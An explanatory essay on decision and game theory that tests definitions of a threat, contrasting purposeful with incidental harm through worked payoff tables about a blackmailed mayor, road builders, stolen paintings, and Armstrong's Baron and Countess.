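# What makes an act a threat: purposeful and incidental harm in decision theory

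## Why threats need a definition

In decision theory and game theory, a threat is roughly an announcement by one agent that it will harm another unless the other complies. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Some writers in both fields advise a rational agent to refuse threats but accept trades. An agent can follow that advice only if it can tell threats from trades, which is harder than it looks.

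Suppose someone releases a damaging secret about a mayor because the mayor will not pay for silence, and a builder runs a road through a family's home because going around would cost slightly more. Even if the two losses are equally bad for the people who bear them, most of us would say that only the mayor faced a threat. The reason for the harm seems to make the difference. The mayor's loss is purposeful because the holder of the secret released it because the mayor minded. The builder would have destroyed the home whether or not the family minded, so the family's loss is incidental.

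The threatener is the agent who may do the harm, and the target is the agent who would suffer it. Extortion means obtaining something by threatening harm. *Blackmail / Extortion* (2020), a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate has taken place, restricts "blackmail" to threats to reveal information about someone, true or false. Forum posts often use "blackmail" for every kind of extortion.

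### Utilities, policies and commitments

An agent's utility function gives each possible outcome a number. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and a larger gap between two numbers means a stronger preference. The agent can also use the numbers to compare gambles. For example, an even chance of −100 or 0 is worth −50. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every outcome's number doesn't change the agent's choices.

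A policy is a rule for what an agent would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. A commitment is a policy that the agent will follow even after it starts to hurt the agent. A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out, and a refusal can be credible in the same sense.

How an agent becomes committed matters less than one might expect. *Pre-Commitment* (2021), another LessWrong reference page, distinguishes formal commitments, in which an agent takes a visible step such as handing over a deposit or rewriting its own source code, from effective commitments, which are whatever the agent is going to do. An observer who knew the agent well enough could predict its behaviour in either case, though the visible step makes the prediction easier.

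### The argument for refusing

A LessWrong user who wanted to know whether commitments can protect against extortion set the problem up with a newly elected mayor who has many dark secrets. Plenty of people are planning to exploit them. The mayor goes on a livestream and has a hypnotist implant the suggestion never to give in, in a world where such suggestions are unbreakable. The user gave the game these payoffs:

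| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes the threat | target −10, threatener 20 | target −100, threatener −1 |
| Threatener makes no threat | target 0, threatener 0 | target 0, threatener 0 |

A mayor who has made no commitment decides what to do only after the demand arrives. Paying gives the mayor −10 and refusing gives −100, so the mayor pays. The threatener can foresee this, and expects 20 from making the threat and 0 from leaving the mayor alone. So the threatener makes the threat, and the mayor ends up with −10.

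If the hypnotised mayor is in the same position, the threatener knows that the mayor will not pay and can ignore the left-hand column. Making the threat would give the threatener −1 and staying away gives 0, so the threatener stays away and the mayor ends up at 0. The commitment goes untested because the threatener can see that testing it would produce the worst result in the table.

The refusal has to be very reliable, though. If the threatener thinks the mayor will pay with probability *p*, the threat is worth 20*p* − (1 − *p*), or 21*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/21. A mayor who refused nineteen times out of twenty would still be barely worth threatening. Refusing also has to deter most threateners to benefit the mayor. Suppose a mayor who pays is always threatened and so loses 10, while a fraction *q* of threateners go ahead against a mayor who refuses, through ignorance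 or spite. Refusing then loses 100*q* on average, so it is the better policy as long as *q* is below one in ten.

A harder problem is how the mayor can keep to the policy without a hypnotist. Pruss (2015) considered agents who follow causal decision theory, meaning that they pick whichever act has the best effects from that moment on. Such an agent would have benefited from adopting a policy of refusing. But if a demand arrives anyway, the agent does better by dropping the policy, and a threatener who expects this has good reason to make the demand. Pruss suggested modeling a commitment as a change in the agent's own utility function. In the mayor's table, paying beats refusing by 90, so the mayor will keep refusing only if breaking the commitment would itself feel worse than a loss of 90.

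The threatener's credibility matters just as much. It is implicit in the table, where the threatener has no chance to reconsider after a refusal and avoid the loss of 1 from carrying out the threat. In Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), a Baron threatens to reveal his affair with a Countess unless she pays him. If he can credibly commit and she reasons perfectly, she pays and he never reveals anything, so it makes no difference how badly the revelation would hurt him. Armstrong has him also threaten to burn his own palace and sell his children, still without risk. Similarly, if the −1 in the mayor's table were −1,000, a threatener who was certain of payment would still make the threat. The size of the loss matters only when payment is uncertain. At −1,000, the threat is worth making only if the chance of payment is above about 98 percent.

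The argument also assumes that the target's own policy determines whether the threat is worth making. *Blackmail, continued* (2014) endorses always resisting, and doing so publicly, but then considers threats against a whole group. Its example is American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one. When a defendant rejects the offer, prosecutors must sometimes go to trial and win an enormous sentence to keep up the pressure on others. One defendant's policy of refusing barely changes what prosecutors gain from everyone else, and some defendants who refuse do suffer the threatened harm.

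### Why not refuse every demand?

The simplest way to build a valuable reputation for refusing would be to turn down everyone who asks for something in exchange. This policy would require no definition of a threat, but it would also rule out trade.

Imagine a seller with the same stakes as the mayor's threatener. A completed sale is worth 20 to the seller, and a wasted approach costs 1. The buyer badly needs the goods and would come out 90 ahead after paying the price:

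| | Buyer pays | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the offer | buyer 90, seller 20 | buyer 0, seller −1 |
| Seller makes no offer | buyer 0, seller 0 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

A reputation for refusing saved the mayor 10, but it leaves the buyer worse off. A seller who anticipates a refusal expects −1 from approaching the buyer and 0 otherwise, so the seller stays away and the buyer gets 0 instead of 90.

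The buyer cannot avoid this mistake by comparing only paying and refusing, because paying is better by 90 in both tables. Subtracting 100 from both of the buyer's payoffs once the offer is made doesn't change the buyer's preferences, and it gives −10 and −100, the same as the mayor's payoffs. The two situations differ only in how these payoffs compare with the outcome in which the other party never turned up. That outcome is better than either option for the mayor, but no better than refusing for the buyer.

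But that outcome is out of reach by the time a demand arrives. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) asked why something that can no longer happen should matter so much, and how an agent could tell threats from trades by their payoffs alone. He pointed out that without an answer, abstaining from harm looks exactly like doing good, so a stranger who does not blow up your car has made you a charitable gift. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" might not name a simple property of a decision problem. It might instead be how the mind's advice not to cooperate feels, after a process the person does not understand has already classified the situation. If he is right, following the rule "don't respond to blackmail" depends mostly on intuition to recognize blackmail. That may be enough for people, who mostly agree about cases like the car bomb, but it doesn't help anyone who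 wants to write the rule down.

The road shows that mistakes about harm are expensive too. Suppose the detour would cost the builder 1 and the road would cost the family 100. If the family offers 10 for the detour, the builder comes out 9 ahead and the family loses 10 where it would have lost 100. A family that regards this as paying off an extortionist, and refuses on principle, loses the house. Its reputation for firmness does not help, because the builder chose the route on cost and never expected a payment. (A builder who learns that families pay may start drawing routes through houses on purpose, and extortion can then pass for ordinary construction.)

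Eliezer Yudkowsky developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares. In their theory, an agent assesses the whole rule by which it decides. In *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, CronoDAS (2025) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He compares the agent to a rock, which does the same thing whatever anyone says to it. Since copying a rock is easy, he argues, a rational agent should not end up worse off than one. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss just to punish certain ways of deciding.

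Yudkowsky's example builds on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either presses it. He also lets each player read the other's program, or rely on the other's record of keeping its word. Against a naive opponent, a player can threaten to press Nuke unless the opponent cooperates, and then defect against that cooperation. The player would have no reason to press Nuke against a "rock", an opponent that always defects, so the naive opponent does worse than a rock because it responds to the threat. But two rocks are stuck with mutual defection, which players who can read each other's programs can avoid. A good policy therefore has to ignore threats to press Nuke while remaining open to conditional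 cooperation. CronoDAS objects that an extortionist might nuke the occasional rock to keep its other victims compliant, which would make this a contest between commitments.

Deterrence makes it even harder to sort threats from other acts. The Eisenhower administration promised massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. The United States could describe this promise as a commitment that protected an existing peace, and the Soviet Union could just as well describe it as a threat. If both governments had followed a strict rule of ignoring threats, they would have needed to agree on which description was correct.

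### Where the proposed definition comes from

In the LessWrong discussion about the mayor, a commenter tried to define "threat" as Yudkowsky uses it, mostly in *Planecrash*. This is a very long work of fiction, written as a series of forum posts, with lectures on probability and decision theory worked into the plot. Yudkowsky wrote it under the pen-name Iarwain with a co-author who signs as lintamande. As far as the commenter could tell, a threat is a case in which someone will, counterfactually, purposefully minimise someone else's utility function. The commenter gave the two harms as examples, and thought that releasing the secret would count and building the road would not.

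The definition includes "counterfactually" to cover cases like Armstrong's Baron. When a threat works, the threatened harm doesn't happen, so a definition has to cover what the threatener would do in a situation that may never arise. "Minimise" is probably too strong, since the mayor's threatener only needs an outcome bad enough to make payment attractive, not the worst one possible.

Another participant objected to the word "purposefully", pointing out that source code "just does stuff" and asking what it could mean for a program to do something on purpose. Someone replied with a definition that doesn't rely on intentions. An agent acts on purpose, in this sense, when it does something conditional on the other agent's utility function disvaluing it. In the reply's example, an agent builds a highway between the stars through an inhabited planet. If it chose that route because it is the fastest,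 it is not purposefully minimising the inhabitants' utility, however much they hate the highway. The harm is purposeful if the agent goes through the planet because the inhabitants mind, and would otherwise have gone around.

This account is a reader's tentative reconstruction. Yudkowsky's remarks about Nuke suggest a somewhat different idea, in which a player sets up the threat only because of how they predict the opponent will respond. This idea is about whether the target will give way, and doesn't directly address what the target dislikes. The two ideas agree about the secret and the road, but they may differ in other cases.

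The reply in the thread leads to the utility test, which is whether the actor would still choose the act if the target did not disvalue it. Yudkowsky's rock fits better with the response test, which is whether the act would still be worth doing if the target could not be influenced. The expectation test is whether the target gains or loses by being known as someone who pays. This is close to a remark under Nesov's post that people want a threatener to pick somebody else and a trader to pick them.

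## Would the act be chosen if the target did not mind?

The forum reply about the interstellar highway is only a few sentences long and leaves several questions open. The formula below helps to identify them. It is a reconstruction, and nobody in the thread proposed it in this form.

Suppose an actor can do something that affects a target. Let a(u) be what the actor does when it takes the target's utility function to be u. The target's real utility function is u_B. Let u_0 be the same function with one change: the target is now indifferent to the matter at stake, such as the route of a road. The harm is purposeful if

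u_B(a(u_B)) < u_B(a(u_0))

The left side is how well the target does when the actor knows what the target minds. The right side is how well the target would do if the actor behaved as it would toward someone indifferent. Both sides use the target's real utility function, because the question is how much the real target loses. If the left side is lower, the target is worse off because it minds. If the two sides are equal, the target would have suffered any loss anyway, so the loss is incidental.

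For a conditional threat, a(u) has to be a whole policy, and the comparison applies to what that policy prescribes after a refusal. In the example of the mayor with dark secrets, the committed threatener responds to a refusal by releasing the secret, which lowers the threatener's own payoff by 1 and gives the mayor −100. A threatener who thought the mayor was indifferent to exposure would have had no reason to adopt this policy, and the mayor would get 0. Since −100 is less than 0, the harm is purposeful.

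Looking only at what actually happens would miss some threats. Suppose a builder threatens to run a road through someone's land unless the owner votes a certain way at the next council meeting, and the owner doesn't care about the vote. The owner complies and loses nothing, so the threat can be identified only by considering what the builder would have done if the owner had refused.

Harm can be purposeful even when the target is almost certain not to refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who has written a computer virus that would cost both the researcher and a wealthy stock-trading program at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the program can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher predicts the program perfectly and releases the virus only when quite sure that the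 program will pay. In practice, then, the program never refuses after a release, but the virus's design still determines what would happen if it did. A researcher who thought the program was indifferent to the loss would expect no payment and would not release the virus, so this harm is purposeful too.

Bluffs are harder to classify. If the builder would go around the land after a refusal, the owner loses nothing by refusing, and the formula gives no purposeful harm even though the owner has plainly heard a threat. One could fix this by applying the formula to what the actor leads the target to expect. But then an actor who never meant to threaten anyone could count as a threatener because of a misunderstanding.

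### Five roads

In each of the following cases, a road costs the landowner 50 if it goes through the land and nothing if it goes around. The builder's costs vary.

| | Builder's cost: through | Builder's cost: around | What the builder does | What the builder would do if the owner were indifferent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheapest route | 100 | 110 | Goes through | Goes through | Incidental |
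| 2. Road as a threat | 120 | 110 | Goes through unless the owner pays 30 | Goes around | Purposeful |
| 3. Detour for sale | 100 | 110 | Goes through unless the owner pays 30 | Goes through | Incidental |
| 4. Tie | 110 | 110 | Goes through because the owner minds | Either | Purposeful, unless the builder would have gone through anyway |
| 5. Considerate builder | 100 | 110 | Goes around because the owner minds | Goes through | None |

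In the first case, the builder saves 10 by going through and would do so whatever the owner felt. The owner gets −50 on both sides of the formula.

When the builder uses the road as a threat, going through costs the builder 10 more than going around. An indifferent owner would never pay to prevent it, so the builder would go around and the owner would get 0. The real owner gets −50 after refusing to pay. Compared with going around, the builder gains 30 if the owner pays and loses 10 if the owner refuses, so the threat is worth making when the chance of payment is above one in four.

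The builder who offers to sell a detour makes the same demand, and the owner again chooses between losing 30 and losing 50. But this builder would cross the land even if the owner didn't mind, because that route is cheaper, so the harm after a refusal is incidental. The detour costs the builder 10 and saves the owner 50, so both gain at any price between those amounts. At 30 they each gain 20. At 49 the owner would gain only 1 and might well feel extorted, but the harm would still be incidental, because the utility test doesn't depend on how the parties divide the gain.

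Rent works the same way. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that agents who refuse threats would still pay rent, because the landlord evicts people who don't pay so as to let the home to somebody else. The landlord would evict even a tenant who didn't mind moving. The post adds the condition that nobody has modified themselves to make the situation look this way.

That condition matters for roads too. The demands in cases 2 and 3 differ only in what the land route costs the builder, which the owner may not be able to see and the builder may be able to change. Suppose the builder in case 2 signs a contract with a penalty of 15 for taking the detour. Going around now costs 125 and going through costs 120. If we start the test after the signing, the harm is incidental, because the builder would now go through anyone's land. If we start before it, the harm is purposeful,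 because a builder facing an indifferent owner would never have signed. We can fix this by applying the formula to the actor's whole course of action, including any steps that made the harmful option cheaper than the alternative. But the target then has to know how the builder's costs came about, which a builder with something to hide won't reveal.

In the case of the tie, both routes cost the builder 110, and the builder goes through because the owner dislikes it. This is spiteful, but it adds nothing to the builder's costs. a(u_0) no longer has a single value, because nothing settles what the builder would do if the owner were indifferent. If the builder would toss a coin, an owner who minds could expect −25, which is better than the actual −50. If the builder would go through out of habit, the owner gets −50 either way, and the spite made no difference. The formula needs a rule for breaking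 ties before it can give a verdict.

Spite can also be present without affecting the choice. A builder who hates the owner enjoys building through the owner's land, but would have done so without the spite because that route is 10 cheaper. The harm is therefore incidental. This classification seems right for an agent deciding whether to refuse, because the builder will take that route whatever the agent's policy on threats. It is less obviously right for someone deciding whether to blame the builder.

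The formula needs an inequality because an act can depend on what the target wants and still benefit the target. The considerate builder would put a road through an indifferent owner's land, but takes a detour for this owner, even though it leaves the builder 10 worse off. The owner gets 0 instead of −50. A definition that required only that a(u_B) differ from a(u_0) would count ordinary kindness like this as purposeful harm.

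### Indifferent to what?

The forum reply compared inhabitants who mind a highway through their planet with inhabitants who would mind a highway around it. Taken literally, this reverses the target's preferences rather than making the target indifferent, so an owner who would have lost 50 from the road now gains 50 from it.

Reversal settles the tie, since a spiteful builder would go around if the owner wanted the road. It can also detect spite that did not change the builder's choice. Suppose going through costs 100, going around costs 105, and the builder would spend up to 8 to annoy the owner. This builder goes through whether the owner minds or is indifferent, but pays the extra 5 to go around if the owner wants the road. The harm is therefore purposeful under reversal, even though it is incidental when we compare the real owner with an indifferent one.

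But reversal misses some extortion. Using the costs in case 2, suppose the builder earns goodwill worth 15 by building a road for someone who wants it. Going through that owner's land then costs 105, against 110 for the detour, so the owner would get the road without paying. An owner who minds and refuses to pay 30 also gets the road. Since the builder goes through either way, the extortion looks incidental. Only an indifferent owner would get the detour. This is a serious defect because most actors who make threats are also happy to please people when they benefit from it, so indifference is the better test.

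Under u_0, the target has to be indifferent to the act but not to what is demanded. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes an example of such a target in a prompt for a language model that acts for the target of a threat. Agent A demands that Agent B submit to it for ten years, and says that it will otherwise waste its own resources on useless actions. The prompt calls this threat moot because the consequence has no material impact on B. B is indifferent to how A spends its resources, but presumably not to ten years of submission. If the owner were indifferent to money as well as to the road, they might hand over 30 on request, and the builder would still have a reason to demand it.

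A target's attitude to giving in can also change while its attitude to the harm stays the same. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an artificial agent could make itself a poor target for blackmail by publicly changing its utility function so that giving in would greatly lower its utility. This resembles Pruss's suggestion to model a commitment as a change in the agent's own preferences. Such an agent minds the threatened harm as much as before, but the blackmailer leaves it alone because it won't give in. An agent indifferent to the harm wouldn't give in either, since it would have nothing to fear. The utility test requires changing only the target's attitude to the harm.

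For some acts, it is hard to imagine a target who doesn't mind. The commenter who proposed the definition had this difficulty with refusing an unfair split, because it is unclear what would count as an unfair share of something the other person doesn't value.

### Preferences, beliefs and reactions

The blackmail-resistant agent has to change its utility function publicly, because a blackmailer who didn't know about the change would go ahead as before. The formula likewise concerns what the actor believes the target's preferences are. If we changed the owner's real preferences without the builder knowing, the builder would act the same way, and every harm would count as incidental.

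Mistakes complicate this. A builder who wrongly thinks the owner doesn't mind is acting on u_0, so the left side of the formula should use the builder's actual choice, a(u_0), and the harm is incidental. A spiteful builder who wrongly thinks the owner does mind might spend an extra 10 to go through the land. This is a failed attempt at harm, so there is no loss to classify.

We also have to decide whether the target's behaviour changes along with its preferences. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for working out what would happen if part of a game were different. It distinguishes changes that come before the agents choose their policies, to which everyone can adapt, from changes that come afterwards, to which no one can. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to changes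 that only some agents can see.

Suppose the owner in case 2 stops minding about the road. A builder who doesn't know this still makes the usual demand, even if the owner will no longer pay. So does a builder who knows it but expects the owner to keep paying out of habit. The builder takes the detour only after realising that the owner no longer minds and will therefore no longer pay. Spite is simpler, because the builder in the tie needs only to learn that the road no longer annoys anyone.

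Hammond and colleagues give a general reason for this difference. In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm uses an automated hiring system that has data on the worker's education but not on whether the worker is lazy. To work out the worker's best policy, we need to know the hiring rule. Once we know it, the firm's preferences add nothing, because they affect the worker only through the rule.

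The same reasoning applies to a builder who cares only about money. The owner's dislike of the road affects the builder's choice of route only through the owner's willingness to pay. The builder would also threaten an indifferent owner who somehow still paid 30 whenever asked, so if we hold the owner's behaviour fixed, the utility test classifies case 2 as incidental. To identify extortion by self-interested agents, the test has to let the target's behaviour change. In such cases "because the target minds" means "because of what the target will do about it", which makes the utility test very similar to the response test. The two tests can still give different results when the actor cares directly about the target's feelings, as a spiteful builder does.

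If both sides can adapt, there may be more than one reasonable outcome. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither agent could do better by changing only its own. Case 2 has at least two such equilibria. In one, the builder threatens everyone and the owner pays. An owner who refused would lose 50 instead of 30, and a builder who gave up threatening would lose the 30. In the other, the owner always refuses and the builder always goes around. This builder would lose 10 by starting to make threats, and the owner would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay. The people and costs are the same in both, but the builder's policy contains a purposeful harm in the first equilibrium and no harm in the second.

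In general, a(u_B) is a set of policies. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by giving the answer for every equilibrium, or by asking whether something is true in all of them or in at least one. For an agent worried about extortion, "at least one" is the safer version of the utility test because it picks out situations where a threat could arise, though it also picks out many where nobody has made one. An agent who has already received a demand can judge more accurately, because the demand shows that the builder isn't following the harmless policy.

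A further problem arises if the actor is a computer program. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic program will do exactly one thing, and that there was no satisfactory theory of what "would happen" if it did something else. The utility test partly avoids this problem because it concerns what the program would do given different information. If the program reads the target's utility function from a file, we can put u_0 in the file and run the program again. But the researcher with the virus reads the target's whole source code. To test that researcher, we would have to write an indifferent version of the trading program, and some of the many ways to do this would also change how the program responds to demands. The test is even harder to apply if the two agents are copies of each other, because a target with different preferences would no longer be a copy of the actor.

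### Paintings, bridges and games

The road cases are clearer than cases of theft, partly because the builder has only two routes. Someone who steals a painting to sell to a dealer would take it just as readily from an owner who did not mind, so the owner's loss is incidental. Someone who steals it to sell back to the owner depends on the owner's attachment to it, so the loss is purposeful. Calling a loss incidental means only that the owner's distress played no part in the decision, and the act can still be a crime.

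Many thieves could either sell a stolen painting or ransom it. Say the painting is worth 100 to its owner, a dealer would pay 40, and the owner would pay a ransom of 60. A thief who would take on the trouble and risk of the burglary for less than 40 will steal the painting anyway, and the ransom is simply a better price. A thief who would need between 40 and 60 steals only because of the ransom. Both might send the same ransom note, word for word. An owner who is known never to pay will deter the second thief but not the first, and will lose to the first a painting worth 100 that the owner could have had back for 60.

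As with the builder's contract, the result depends on where we start. Once the painting is in the thief's van, even a thief who came only for the ransom would rather sell it to a dealer than throw it away. If we test only what happens after the theft, that thief counts as making no threat, just like a shopkeeper. To get the right answer, we have to include the decision to steal.

The formula can also divide a single loss into parts. Suppose burning the painting would upset the owner by 20 more than selling it would. A thief who would have stolen it anyway now threatens to burn it unless the owner pays. If the owner refuses, the thief burns it and the owner gets −120. If the thief had thought the owner was indifferent, the thief would have sold the painting to the dealer, and the owner, who does mind, would get −100. So 100 of the loss is incidental and 20 is purposeful. This creates a problem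 for an owner who refuses all purposeful harm, because the thief's demand is both an offer to trade and a threat.

An act of war can be purposeful harm by the formula without being a threat. An army blows up a bridge because the enemy needs it to move tanks. The army wouldn't do this if the enemy had no need of the bridge, so the harm is purposeful. But the army isn't making a threat, because it has made no demand and the enemy can't save the bridge by becoming known for refusing demands.

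We can avoid this result by holding the enemy's behaviour fixed. We imagine an enemy who wouldn't regret losing the bridge but would still drive tanks across it if it were there. The army would destroy that enemy's bridge too, so the harm counts as incidental. But holding behaviour fixed is also what made the test miss the extortion in case 2, and missing extortion is a much worse error than the original one.

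It is simpler to accept that the harm is purposeful and add a second condition for calling it a threat, that the actor's policy would spare the target in return for some concession. An army that will destroy a bridge unless the enemy leaves a nearby town meets this condition, but the army that destroys the bridge to stop the tanks does not. The condition has to cover unspoken concessions, or a threatener could avoid meeting it by leaving the demand implicit. This makes the condition harder to check, but it doesn't change how the road cases are classified, except that the spite in the tie is purposeful harm but not a threat.

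Even with the extra condition, the test covers some ordinary business practices. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* described nineteenth-century railways that put uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. The railways chose those benches because passengers minded them, and anyone who paid more could avoid them. Another commenter replied that in Bombay the first- and second-class carriages were the same but the fares differed, and that second class was more crowded. Nobody had to make the second-class carriages worse, although passengers paid the higher fare only because they disliked crowds.

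A hard bench is strategically similar to a threat, because the company would have no reason to make the benches uncomfortable if no passenger would ever pay to escape them. The commenter also noted that people really dislike this sort of pricing. However, one passenger who refuses to pay on principle will be uncomfortable and change nothing, much like a single defendant who turns down a plea bargain. The test correctly identifies the company's reason for the harm, but a passenger can't decide which ticket to buy from that alone.

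In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If we make the opponent indifferent to the outcome but keep the game zero-sum, the actor must be indifferent too, and has no reason to prefer one move to another. Compared with the arbitrary move an indifferent actor would make, taking the opponent's queen looks like purposeful harm, and so does nearly everything else a competent player does.

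Keeping the actor's own payoffs fixed repairs the test for the chess player but not for the spiteful builder. A chess player who wants the prize money would take the queen whether or not the opponent minded losing, so the harm is incidental. But the builder would also keep his pleasure in going through the land after the owner stopped minding, so the test would count his spiteful harm as incidental too. To handle both cases, we would have to separate the payoffs that concern the target's feelings from those that don't, and change only the former. We may not be able to infer that division from the actor's choices toward the real target.

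The answer matters little in chess, because two players whose interests are completely opposed have nothing to trade and lose nothing by refusing every offer. The distinction between purposeful and incidental harm matters much more in another example from the comments on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, in which someone who enjoys blowing up cars demands $10,000 not to blow up yours. If they enjoy the explosion, they would blow up the car even if you didn't mind, so the harm is incidental, like the road in case 3. The harm is purposeful if what they enjoy is your distress. The commenter thought you were being blackmailed either way, and most car owners would probably agree.

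The less intuitive verdict has some merit. A reputation for refusing won't protect your car from someone who simply likes explosions, and it may be worth paying them to stop. But the same could be true of someone who enjoys your distress enough to act without any hope of payment. The utility test classifies these two people differently even though a refusal would deter neither. If we want a definition mainly to decide whom to refuse, the test draws the line in the wrong place, and no adjustment to u_0 will move it.

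The test also has trouble with actors who want a reaction that doesn't depend on dislike. The forum reply raised this case and tentatively concluded that destroying a planet to make its inhabitants react in some useful way isn't purposeful if the builder would have done it even if they didn't dislike it. Suppose going through the land costs the builder 120 and going around costs 110, but going through would force the owner to move into a flat that the builder is trying to let, and the rent is worth 25 to the builder. An owner who didn't mind moving would still have to rent the flat, so the builder goes through in either case and the loss of 50 is incidental under this test.

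This builder has nonetheless spent an extra 10 on the road purely to get something out of the owner. *Incidental* is a poor description of that harm in ordinary English. We could call it purposeful by comparing the real owner with one who would neither mind nor move, but then we would be changing the owner's behaviour as well as their preferences, and the dislike would no longer be what makes the harm purposeful. Formal theories of intention have a different starting point. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), for example, defines intention using a causal model, probabilities and the agent's utility function. The builder with the empty flat chose the route because the owner would have to move, not because of how the owner would feel.

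## Would the act pay if the target could not be moved?

The builder with the empty flat went through the land to gain a tenant. If nothing could have persuaded the owner to rent the flat, the builder would have gone around the land. This makes the builder's act a threat under the response test, which classifies a harmful act as a threat if it is worth doing only because the actor expects the target to change its behaviour. The target's feelings matter only if they affect what the target does. Game theorists have worked with a similar idea since the 1950s.

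### Threats, warnings and promises

A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Planecrash* gave the usual game-theoretic definition, learned from Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy*. Alice threatens Bob when she says she will respond to some action of his by doing something that harms them both. The threat should deter Bob if he believes her and would lose more from her response than he gains from his action. He also needs to believe she will leave him alone if he complies, and he has reason to, because her response would harm her too.

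If an action benefits Alice and harms Bob, she can't use it as a threat in this sense, because Bob expects her to take it whatever he does. But she can promise not to take it if he gives her something. A promise, on this definition, commits a person to an act that helps someone else and leaves the promiser worse off.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made a similar distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked, or to cut prices if a competitor does, is only telling the other side what he would have reason to do anyway. If the message works, both sides benefit. Ramming a car that won't give way is different, as is calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages. The threatener has no incentive to do these things, either before or after the other side decides, but he does have an incentive to commit himself to doing them, because a threat that succeeds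 never has to be carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) calls the honest message about one's own incentives a "warning".

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg described a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. He noted that threats are usually implausible because punishing would leave the threatener worse off. A threatener can overcome this by making an irrevocable commitment, by putting up something to forfeit, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or by appearing irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler made his threats plausible by actually being irrational.

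Schelling argued that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener, rejecting the view of the game theorists Luce and Raiffa. He imagined someone who wants the last slice of toast and threatens to blow his own brains out over the other person's new suit. If he has arranged things so that a refusal would force him to do it, and the other person knows this, he gets the toast, just as he would by threatening to throw scrambled eggs.

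Many threats also contain a promise. Schelling gives a game in which the target moves first and the threatener responds:

| | Target complies | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener holds back | target 4, threatener 4 | target 5, threatener 2 |
| Threatener punishes | target 0, threatener 5 | target 1, threatener 1 |

Without commitments, the threatener would hold back after a refusal, since it gets 2 for holding back and only 1 for punishing. The target therefore refuses and gets 5. A threat to punish refusal isn't enough to change this, because the threatener would also punish a target who complied, getting 5 instead of 4. The target would then get 0 for complying and 1 for refusing. The threatener must also promise to hold back after compliance. The target then complies and gets 4, less than the 5 it would have had without either commitment. If the target could reject the promise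 in advance, the threat would be useless, so an offer to hold back doesn't show that a demand is harmless.

A company that tells its vendor to cut prices by 5 percent or lose its business illustrates another commenter's distinction between facts and threats. If the company now pays 100 a month and a rival sells the same goods for 95, it saves 5 by leaving, even if the vendor never gives way. The vendor benefits from the warning because it can now match the price and keep the customer. But if the cheapest alternative costs 108, leaving would cost the company an extra 8 a month. The company is then only pressing for a discount, and the vendor would have been better off if the company had been unable to reach it.

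The response test can be put as a formula. Let T be a policy of harming the target unless it complies, and let N be the actor's best policy that leaves the target alone. R is how the actor expects the target to respond to T, and K is what the target would do if nothing could influence it. If v is the actor's payoff, T is a threat when

v(T, R) > v(N, K) ≥ v(T, K)

The first inequality means the policy is worth adopting if the target responds as expected. The second means it would gain the actor nothing if the target could not be moved. Payoffs here are measured against staying with the vendor at 100. The company with no cheaper supplier has payoffs of 5, 0 and −8, so it is making a threat. For the company with a cheaper supplier, v(T, K) is 5, so the second inequality fails and the message is a warning.

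To be a threat, T must also harm the target. A tailor who cuts a suit to one customer's measurements would waste cloth if the customer could not be persuaded to pay. The tailor's payoffs satisfy both inequalities, but the suit is not a threat because it does not harm the customer.

As with the utility test, the result can depend on when we start. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would have gained him $3,000 before the bet, but now it would lose him $2,000. When he tells the seller that he won't go above $16,000, he is telling the truth about his incentives. Schelling notes that when a commitment comes before the message about it, the message is in effect a warning. To identify the threat, we have to apply the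 response test to the commitment as well.

### The Baron's four tactics

*The Blackmail Equation*, in which Armstrong sets out a model he credits to Yudkowsky, gives exact payoffs for the Baron who threatens to reveal his affair with the Countess:

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |

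Exposure leaves the Baron and the Countess each 100 worse off, and a payment moves 10 from her to him. The Baron acts after the Countess, so he can choose a rule for responding to each of her choices. There are four possible rules, which Armstrong calls tactics. The last column below shows the Baron's payoff from each tactic if the Countess never paid.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Baron's payoff | Baron's payoff if she never pays |
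|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Keeps silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Not-a-word | Keeps silent | Keeps silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Keeps silent | Reveals | Pay | 10 | −100 |

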